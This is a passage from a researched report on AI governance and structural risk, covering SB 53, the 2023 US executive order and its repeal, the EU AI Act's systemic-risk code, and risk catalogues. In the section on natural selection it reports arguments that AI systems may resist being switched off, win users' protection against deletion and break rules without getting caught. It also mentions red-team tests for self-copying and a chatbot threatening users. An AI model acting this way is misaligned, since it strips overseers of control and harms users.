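| California SB 1047 | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | A developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A developer of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

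These company-based laws still use a compute threshold, because a law for frontier developers has to define a frontier model. Revenue only separates the large developers from the small ones. SB 53 therefore does not cover a firm that reaches the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however much it earns.

### Do company rules reach structural causes?

Laws that regulate companies can address some of the risks that tests of individual models miss. A test of the software in Uber's self-driving car would have revealed little about the company's safety culture, which the NTSB blamed for much of the 2018 crash. A law that requires a company to publish its safety plan and protects its whistleblowers can affect its safety culture. It can also cover the months when the company uses a powerful model internally, before any release triggers a test.

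Binding every rival at once reduces the pressure from competitors, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued, but a rule for models can do that just as well as a rule for companies. The effect depends on how many competitors the law binds, and a state law binds only those that do business in the state. The revenue test also exempts smaller developers, which may have the most to gain from taking risks to catch up.

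The larger limit of these laws is the kind of harm they address. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition therefore covers accidents and misuse but leaves out harms that don't come from a single incident, such as AI making hidden missiles easier to find, a news industry losing its readers, or an economy coming to depend on a few firms.

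One provision of SB 53 is more structural. It set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers an alternative to the big companies' hardware. That provision doesn't depend on regulating a model or a company. Governments could also impose structural duties on large AI developers, much as competition law already imposes special duties on dominant firms. So far, California and New York have used company size mainly to decide who must publish safety plans and report incidents.

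## What did the 2023 US executive order do about AI's effects on society, and what survived its repeal?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. People mostly remember it for requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That requirement takes up about one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, while about 15 pages cover competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

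An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct them to use powers that Congress has already granted, but it can't create new ones, and the next president can revoke it with a signature.

### The duty on developers

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their models from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people look for a system's flaws, such as whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute for most models and 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

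Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

Companies had to report a model's test results to the government, but they didn't need permission to release the model, even if it did badly. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Apart from planned rules for cloud computing providers, the order put almost no other new duties on private companies.

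### The societal provisions

The table lists the main societal provisions, with dates worked out from the order's deadlines, which ran from the day Biden signed it.

| Subject | What the order required | Agency and deadline | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Act against collusion and concentrated control of inputs such as chips and data | All agencies making AI policy, no date | General instruction |
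| Competition | Consider using existing powers to keep AI markets fair | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), no date | Encouragement only |
| Research | Pilot a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers | National Science Foundation, 28 January 2024 | Programme |
| Workers | Report on AI's effects on the labour market | Council of Economic Advisers, 27 April 2024 | Study |
| Workers | Report on how well federal programmes could support displaced workers | Labor Department, 27 April 2024 | Study |
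| Workers | Principles for employers on job losses, job quality and data about staff | Labor Department, 27 April 2024 | Voluntary guidance |
| Civil rights | Explain how housing law applies to tenant screening and online adverts | Housing Department, 27 April 2024 | Guidance on existing law |
| Civil rights | Explain how to avoid discrimination when hiring with AI | Labor Department, 29 October 2024 | Guidance for federal contractors |
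| Civil rights | Report on AI in policing, sentencing and prisons | Attorney General, 29 October 2024 | Study |
| Patients | Set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI | Health Department, 29 October 2024 | Voluntary programme |
| Privacy | Review the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers | Office of Management and Budget (OMB), no date | Internal review |
| Federal use | Write rules on AI officials and minimum safeguards | OMB, 28 March 2024 | Binding on agencies |

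Another provision addressed part of epistemic security. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to label AI-generated content and prove where it came from, and the OMB was later to tell agencies how to label their own. The provision was in the safety and security section, next to the duty on developers, so even that section covered more than models.

### Which provisions were structural?

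Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether the risk would have been much lower if one agent had behaved better. Most of the order's civil rights provisions address risks that would have been. If a landlord's screening software rejects an applicant because it misreads her eviction record, a better program or a more careful landlord would prevent the harm. The same is true when an automated system wrongly refuses someone a public benefit. For these cases, the order told the Health and Agriculture Departments to address appeals to a human reviewer. Many scholars call discrimination structural in another sense, because it persists across many institutions, but these remedies work on one tool or one decision at a time.

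The provisions on competition and jobs are much closer to the 2019 idea. A single employer that declines to replace its staff barely affects wages across the economy, and a single cloud company that treats its rivals fairly does not change the rest of the market. The research pool is structural too, because it affects who can afford to do AI research. Privacy, one of the 2019 essay's examples, falls in between. The government buys a lot of personal data, but the order only required the OMB to examine what agencies were buying.

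The structural provisions were also the weakest. Biden could only encourage the FTC, because it is an independent regulator and the order's definition of an agency excludes such regulators. On jobs, he asked for two studies and some advice to employers. A president can't create a new benefit for displaced workers without Congress, so the Labor Department's report was supposed to identify possible legislation. For large models, however, the White House could stretch an existing national defence law to cover them. This legal difference is probably much of the reason the rules for models were binding and the rest mostly weren't.

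The order also did nothing about competitive pressure on safety. Its competition provisions were meant to bring more companies into the market. That should keep power from concentrating in a few firms, but it might also give each company more reason to release a model before testing it properly. Reporting test results could have eased that pressure only if poor results had consequences.

### The repeal

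Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was number 59 on the list in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* puts that list's total at 78 orders and memoranda. In the first document's statement of purpose, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but didn't mention AI. He also revoked two earlier orders, on racial equity and on policing, that the AI order's civil rights provisions had relied on.

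The replacement, Executive Order 14179, followed on 23 January. It makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He gave the OMB 60 days to revise its rules on federal use and his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

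In *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House argued that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle companies and threaten American leadership in technology. It also wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The 2024 Republican platform had already made both complaints. The first complaint mostly concerns the duty on developers, and the second fits the civil rights provisions better.

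Critics of the repeal can answer that the order burdened companies very little. The reporting duty applied to a few very rich developers, most of which were already running the kind of tests it covered, and nearly everything else was a study, advice or an instruction to the government itself. Supporters of the repeal can reasonably reply that businesses treat a regulator's guidance as a warning, and that a duty to report can grow into a duty to get permission. The order did ask the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training and release of models that might help with weapons. It was probably more a first step towards regulation than a heavy burden in itself.

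### What lapsed and what continued

The reporting duty lapsed. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when the order was repealed. The instructions to promote competition lapsed too, although the FTC had used its own powers to study the big cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff published a report on them three days before the repeal. The Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to ensure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation.

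The studies were harder to undo, because nearly all the deadlines for the order's work on societal effects had passed by the time it was repealed, after 448 days. The Council of Economic Advisers had published its labour-market report in July 2024, and the Labor Department had published its principles for employers that May and a fuller set of practices in October. After the repeal, no one was obliged to follow them up. The housing guidance explained laws that Congress passed decades ago and that remain in force. The hiring guidance lost its main basis, because it explained federal contractors' duties under a 1965 executive order that Trump revoked on 21 January 2025.

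The rules on federal use of AI survived best. The OMB issued them on 28 March 2024, the day they were due, and replaced them on 3 April 2025 with the memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) finds the old and new guidance similar. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer, test important systems before using them, assess the likely effects, monitor the results and let people intervene. The new memo merges the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one called "high-impact", and agencies that exempt a system from the safeguards must now say so publicly.

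The revision did weaken the guidance in some ways. It moved the deadline for agencies to comply from December 2024 to April 2026. Its list of high-impact uses no longer includes the two examples closest to epistemic security, election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. A government fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk recast the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", which may make them less willing to stop a project. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the main requirements remained on paper but that it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

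A companion memo on buying AI addresses structural risk more directly than either version of the rules on using it. The memo directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, and it bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Brookings expects such rules to affect the private market indirectly, because suppliers rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers. This effect is plausible but depends on agencies writing the rules into their contracts.

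### Workers and model testing under Trump

The Action Plan brought the labour questions back in a different form. It told the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Commerce Department to use data they already collect to study how AI affects jobs and wages, and it told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to continue that work. It also proposed using federal money to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. A permanent research programme is better for tracking structural change over time than the single report Biden ordered, provided the government pays for it.

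But the Action Plan dropped most of what Biden had wanted from employers. The 2023 order had called for collective bargaining, better jobs and limits on surveillance at work. The plan instead concentrates on teaching workers to use AI and moving them into new jobs. It assumes AI will spread through workplaces and helps people adapt, while Biden's order tried, without much force, to influence how employers used it.

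Model testing also continued under another name. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to do much of the work on tests and guidelines that the order assigned to the department's standards agency. Because the order hadn't created the institute, the repeal didn't abolish it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also told it to assess rival countries' AI systems and oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies.

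### Federal policy to late 2026

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, seeking one federal standard to replace "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he warned that China would otherwise "easily catch us in the AI race". This is competitive pressure of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, acting on a government instead of a company. The order's example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. That law regulates how people use AI in decisions, so the campaign against state rules went beyond frontier models.

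In June 2026, Trump ordered the government to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers give it early access to their models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The tests will determine which models the framework covers. Biden's order had relied on training compute, pending a better criterion from the Commerce Department. Trump also ruled out using his order to create a mandatory licence. The accord he and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary too. Critics of the repeal can fairly point out that the government is again seeking information about the most capable models but now depends on companies to volunteer it.

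### Did model rules push out the societal ones?

The repeal isn't evidence that model rules had an advantage over structural ones, because it removed both on the same day and Trump had objections to each. The order itself is some evidence against the idea that American policy had set aside AI's effects on society by 2023, since the government worked on models and society together and gave society far more pages. But the duty on model developers had legal force from the start, while the structural provisions were mostly studies and encouragement. If model rules did have an advantage, it came from the powers available to the president and existed well before the repeal.

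Federal policy since then doesn't settle the matter either. Trump's June 2026 order has nothing on jobs or market power, but this doesn't necessarily show a further narrowing towards models, because the order is about cybersecurity and the administration had dealt with jobs a year earlier in the Action Plan. Policy on market power was more clearly cut back, since the plan made the FTC more cautious and kept competition mainly as a rule for how the government buys AI.

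## Why does "systemic risk" in EU law refer to single models?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models, as Biden's order briefly did. Legislators justified those duties as a response to "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to what the most advanced models can do, and each developer has to look for it in its own model. In finance and EU platform law, the same term describes harm that comes from connections or sheer scale, which is closer to structural risk.

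### Banks and platforms

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one institution's failure will spread to others through the ties between them. Suppose a bank has assets of €100 million and debts of €95 million, so it can lose €5 million before it is insolvent. It has lent €10 million to a second bank. If the second bank collapses and repays nothing, the first fails too, and its creditors take losses in turn. After the crisis of 2008, regulators began to demand extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. They single out individual banks largely by each bank's place in the system, including its size, how much it lends to and borrows from others, and how easily another firm could take over its work.

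The EU's Digital Services Act uses "systemic risk" for the effects of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. These companies must assess how their services contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The duty falls on individual companies, but the size of their audience triggers it. Companies have interpreted this duty narrowly. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), cites an early analysis which found that platforms had focused on what their users post and neglected the design of their services.

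### What the AI Act means by it

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk in three parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
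- The impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

The second part is broad enough to include most structural risks. The third resembles contagion between banks, except that the harm spreads from a supplier to its customers. The first part narrows the definition most. If a thousand employers screen applicants with the same model and reject the same people, the effect is society-wide. But if a much weaker model would also reject those people, the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities.

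The definition also depends on what else is on the market, so an older model can stop matching the most advanced ones as better models appear, even though it does as much harm as before. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) softens this a little by saying that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. In 2025 the Commission described systemic risks on its website simply as "risks from the most advanced models".

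The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the category. Either technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which legislators left unchanged when they amended other parts of the law in July 2026. Most of the annex criteria that the Commission uses for its own decisions concern the model itself, but one is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

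Under the Act, a model could therefore qualify as posing systemic risk mainly because many firms depend on it, which is something like the approach in finance. However, the Commission would have to choose to designate a model on this basis, while the compute threshold applies automatically.

EU law ties systemic risk to single models largely because of the type of law the AI Act is. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the Act as product safety legislation, the kind of law that requires whoever sells a toy or a lift to show that it is safe. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 concentrated on particular uses of AI, and when legislators later added general-purpose models, the model became the product. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, defended rules at this level by comparing a model to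 a car engine, since it makes more sense to set standards for the engine than to certify every vehicle that contains it. This is a good argument for faults that every product inherits from the model. But just as engine standards do not prevent traffic jams, standards for single models do not address risks that come from many AI systems being used at once.

### From six risks to four

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent chairs and vice-chairs chosen by the EU's AI Office wrote the code, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 proposal for frontier regulation, though he worked on governance, not the list of risks.

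The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 14 November 2024, listed six risks that developers would have to treat as systemic. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the chairs published five weeks later, listed five. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) cut the list to four, and the final safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept those four. In the table, "main" marks a risk that developers had to treat as systemic, and "secondary" marks one that appeared only among broader examples.

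| Risk | First draft, Nov 2024 | Second draft, Dec 2024 | Third draft, Mar 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Loss of control over AI | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Automated AI research | Main | Within loss of control | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
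| Harmful manipulation | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Loss of trust in the media | Within manipulation | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main | Main | Secondary | Secondary |
| Damage to the economy | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary, financial stability only | Secondary, as "economic security" |
| Loss of human agency | Secondary | Secondary | Not named | Not named |
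| Reliance on a few models | Not named | Secondary | Not named | Not named |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Secondary |

Discrimination was the clearest demotion. Many people would call it a society-wide problem, but it is often a fault in a particular system. The removals closest to the 2019 idea of structural risk were smaller and easier to miss. The first draft listed loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" under manipulation, but both disappeared within weeks. The second draft's secondary list included the danger that many systems could fail together because they all rely on a few models, which is very close to systemic risk in finance. That item disappeared in March 2025 and did not return.

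The final text, however, added concentration of power and public mental health to the secondary examples and widened the manipulation risk again. In the third draft, this risk was about pushing people into harmful decisions. The final text also covers distorting the beliefs of large populations. None of the drafts had a large society-wide category, such as job losses or market concentration, on its main list.

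The drafters also changed how they described systemic risk. The first draft allowed for risks that develop gradually and risks where "no clear actor can be identified". The second draft replaced these neutral descriptions with a list of features to look for, including harm that arrives quickly and harm that a few actors can cause. The final text keeps both features. A structural risk usually builds up slowly through the ordinary decisions of many people, so it has neither feature.

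### What a developer must do with the other risks

Under the final text, a company that signs the code must always assess four risks for each model in the category: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but it has to show the Commission in some other way that it is doing so. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

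For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the company first lists those that could come from its model and be systemic, drawing on five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and on the secondary examples. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, and finally decides which ones are systemic. It treats these much as it does the four compulsory risks. It writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and, if not, takes measures to reduce it.

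Under the legal definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. Six further features weigh towards treating a risk as systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, moves quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or can come from a small number of actors.

Suppose most European banks came to rely on one model to detect fraud, so that a single fault could stop payments across the continent. This risk would do well on the six further features, since it would grow with the model's reach, arrive quickly, spread to other firms and start from a single event. But it may not meet the first legal requirement. If a weaker model could do the same job, the danger comes from the banks all choosing the same supplier, and the model's developer could reasonably drop the risk from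 its assessment. If only the most advanced models can do the job, the risk probably stays in the assessment.

A slower structural effect, such as newspapers losing readers to AI summaries, would be harder to classify as a systemic risk. That loss may be hard to reverse, but it isn't quick, no small group causes it, and less capable models can write summaries. The code also has each company assess the risks from its own model. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of the summaries, each could truthfully report that its model did only a small part of the damage, and nobody would have to assess the total.

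The assessment does include some facts about the wider world. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of business users and end users, interactions with other AI systems, and the balance between attackers and defenders. Developers must also consider market analyses and forecasts, and any relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. So if the Office published a study of how much banks depend on one model, developers would at least have to consider it.

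### Why the drafters narrowed the list

The second draft gives the practical reasons most fully. Its drafters chose risks that major international frameworks already recognised, that developers could meaningfully assess, and that earlier work had shown could be assessed to some extent. They acknowledged that developers might be able to assess some risks they could not reduce.

These reasons make sense for a code that a company has to follow. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen and then add safeguards. It can't measure its model's effect on European wages before release, and it couldn't do much about the result except withhold the model, after which employers would probably buy a competitor's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this test to identify structural risks, but here it is a reason to exclude them. The preference for established methods also favours risks that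 AI companies had already chosen to study. Companies have little reason to develop methods for other risks unless a rule requires it.

In March 2025 the drafters gave a more legal reason, saying they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3 requires. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and named the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. They also wanted legal certainty, so that developers would clearly understand how to comply. The AI Office had already noted in the second draft that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all developers, whether or not they sign.

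### Objections from civil society and researchers

CDT argued that the third draft defeats the purpose of the Act by adding a condition that, even after a model counts as posing systemic risk, each risk must be traceable to the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT thought scale should be enough, because the biggest models become the basis for so many products that they amplify old problems as well as creating new ones. The Act's introductory text gives discrimination as an example of a systemic risk. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, so discrimination can depend on capability too.

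The legal argument is closer than CDT suggests, because the words "specific to" are in the Act and the drafters couldn't ignore them. Its case against relying on other laws is stronger:

- The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to finished systems, whose makers often can't change the underlying model.
- The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply to a model developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine that uses the model.
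- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, which leaves out some model developers, and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- Regulators decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a model at all.

CDT was writing about fundamental rights, but the gaps are at least as wide for structural effects. None of these laws makes anyone responsible for assessing what happens when a whole industry depends on two or three models.

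The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, told the AI Office that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". From the opposite direction, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected in its comments (*EU AI Act*) to defining risks "outside of an established scientific consensus". Evidence about society-wide effects is often even weaker, so strictly requiring consensus could shorten the secondary list as well.

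Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that safety depends on who uses a model and in what setting also applies here. The code partly addresses this by instructing developers to consider the surrounding software, the number of users and the setting. But a developer often knows little about what its business customers do with a model, and bank regulators or labour ministries may know much more about that use.

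### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

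Most of the Commission's public work on these rules came earlier. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the code of 10 July 2025 and the 18 July guidelines on the scope of developers' obligations. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced any fine or formal order against the developer of a general-purpose model. Two months is a short time for such a case, and the AI Office may be requesting information without publicising it. No public decision has tested whether a developer could break the law by dismissing a risk to economic security, or a risk from concentration of power, after only a brief look.

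## Did structural risk disappear from lists and rankings of AI risks?

The EU's drafters shortened their list partly because a developer had to be able to assess every item on it. Researchers who catalogue AI risks don't have that constraint, so their lists are a good way to check whether people stopped thinking about structural risk after 2019. Lists alone aren't enough, though, because a risk can appear on every list without anyone thinking it serious, and companies and governments can do nothing about a risk that experts do think is serious.

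### Systemic safety

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three co-authors published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which groups research problems for machine-learning engineers into four areas. Robustness means building systems that withstand attacks and unusual events, monitoring means detecting misuse and hidden flaws, and alignment means getting models to pursue what people actually value. The fourth area, systemic safety, means reducing hazards in the setting in which people use AI, mainly by using machine learning to defend computer systems against hackers and to help leaders make better-informed decisions, for example by forecasting.

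Both parts of systemic safety go beyond the model, and the second is close to epistemic security. But both are engineering work that would give people better tools without changing their incentives. A government with better forecasts would still fear its rival. In the 2019 thought experiment about maize, a correct forecast gave one country a reason to take another's land.

Hendrycks went on to co-found the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. A few weeks after the statement, the Center put out a much longer list for general readers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers by cause:

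- Malicious use, where people intentionally do harm with AI.
- The AI race, where competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
- Organisational risks, where accidents come from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that build it.
- Rogue AIs, where people fail to control systems more intelligent than they are.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", from the Center for AI Safety, calls the cause of the AI race "environmental/structural" and states that failing to stop AI races would be "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". So one of the best-known organisations warning about AI ranked a structural cause first in the summer when frontier regulation took shape.

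### How the race is supposed to work

The military half of the argument starts with Horowitz and colleagues' worry that automated forces could fight faster than commanders can follow. If several countries also automate retaliation, a false alarm could set off attacks and counter-attacks before anyone can step in. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a "flash war" to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. The market soon recovered, but the loss of life in a war could not be undone.

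AI could also make war more likely in less dramatic ways. Leaders who can attack without risking their own soldiers face less opposition at home. A country that can't tell who attacked its power grid may retaliate against the wrong one. If new weapons make it unclear which side is stronger, both may think they can win.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate why leaders might knowingly accept such dangers by imagining a commander who sees a 10% chance that automated weapons will end in catastrophe and a 99% chance of losing a war without them. If automation removed the danger of defeat, a commander who only compared expected losses would automate unless extinction seemed about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9). If the rival makes the same calculation and each side runs an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 19%, and neither gains the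 advantage that made the risk seem worthwhile.

This argument depends heavily on the 99% figure. If the chance of defeat were 20%, extinction would only have to be twice as bad as defeat to make restraint the better choice, and almost anyone would think extinction is that bad. The argument therefore applies mainly to leaders who believe they face near-certain defeat. Their belief need not be accurate, and specialists in nuclear strategy expect governments that fear for their forces to take similar gambles.

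The corporate half relies on past disasters. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, designed the Pinto in only 25 months and put the fuel tank where a rear-end collision could make it explode. Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient aircraft, the 737 MAX, to compete with Airbus, and two crashes, the ones Rohin Shah mentioned, killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues blame the competition as well as Boeing. For AI, they quote Microsoft's chief executive announcing in February 2023 that "a race starts today", weeks before the company's chatbot threatened users.

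Examples chosen because they were disasters can't show how often competition leads to disaster. Airlines also compete hard, and flying is very safe, largely because regulators hold all airlines and manufacturers to the same rules. The airlines' safety record supports the remedy Hendrycks and colleagues propose more than their pessimism about competition itself.

### Natural selection among AI systems

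The most unusual part of the 2023 list concerns evolution. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, base the next generation on the successful ones, and copy their rivals' successes. They say streaming services and social media already work this way, since companies keep the formats that hold people's attention and drop the rest, and a platform that refuses addictive formats loses ground.

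They expect the same process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems that gain influence at people's expense, whether or not they have any intentions. A system will tend to persist if it is hard to switch off because a power grid depends on it, or if it is so charming that users protest against deleting it. Systems with fewer scruples may also have an advantage, because an AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that follows "never break the law".

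Good intentions inside companies wouldn't be enough to stop this. OpenAI began as a non-profit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which then decided it had to sell products too. Both groups had set out to behave differently from their competitors, but structural pressures still shaped what they did with AI.

The weak point is the biological comparison, which may add little. Companies choose which systems to copy, and governments can change those choices by banning some products or making their sellers liable. Animal breeders can likewise select for tameness. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people have only "nominal" influence, because competitors will choose the more selfish system whenever the safer one costs more. But this repeats the argument about competition, so it is no stronger than that argument.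 It would become a separate argument if AI systems did most of the choosing themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to happen as AIs take over the development of other AIs.

### How the 2023 list fits the questions of 2019

The race category covers both questions Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked. Faster warfare and mass unemployment are ways AI changes the conditions in which people make decisions, while hurried releases are a way existing competition affects AI. The category also meets their test for structural risk, since a single company or country that took more care would mostly lose ground to the others.

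The organisational category describes accidents with organisational causes, not structural risk. Its examples are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle, and the suggested causes are a poor safety culture, too little safety research, and managers who suppress internal concerns. Outsiders might also steal a model, or someone might leak it by accident. All of this can happen at one organisation, and that organisation could do a lot about it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend internal and external audits, several layers of defence, and excellent information security. The category is still useful because it leads investigators to look further back than the last step in the causal chain, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted.

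The Uber crash is easier to classify with these two categories than it was in 2019. The career and market pressures behind it fall under the race category, and the weak safety culture is an organisational risk.

Other subjects moved the opposite way, from structural risk to malicious use. In 2020, Dafoe treated epistemic decline and authoritarian lock-in as structural pathways to catastrophe. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues listed the loss of a shared reality under malicious use because they had in mind people spreading propaganda with persuasive AI. They also put permanent concentration of power there, since a regime could achieve it through surveillance and censorship. A reader of the 2023 list would still learn about both risks, but would probably expect someone to be responsible for them.

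The remedies for the race are a mixture. Several are structural in the 2019 sense:

- Binding safety rules, so that careful companies don't lose to careless ones.
- Independently staffed regulators who don't depend on large companies for expertise.
- International coordination.
- Public control of general-purpose AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to document their training data, and they want humans to make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They again include cyberdefence, which was half of systemic safety in 2021, as a way to make AI-powered attacks less likely to succeed. They say rules should give an advantage to companies with higher safety standards rather than those with the best lawyers, but they don't explain how to write such rules, which is the hard part.

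### DeepMind's fourth area

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety lists structural risk as one of four risk areas but addresses only misuse and misalignment. It sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, should prevent most severe ones. It excludes structural risks because they vary so much that each tends to need its own approach, and because they are much harder for an AI developer to address, often requiring new norms or institutions.

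These are sensible reasons for limiting a technical paper. But the paper's definition of structural risk excludes anything that one change could have prevented, so a single company's technical plan was nearly certain to leave such risks out. A company can also do more than write technical plans. Slowing a race would require the agreement of a few firms, including DeepMind, and DeepMind's inability to solve the problem alone is a reason for it to work with the others.

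### How many lists include it?

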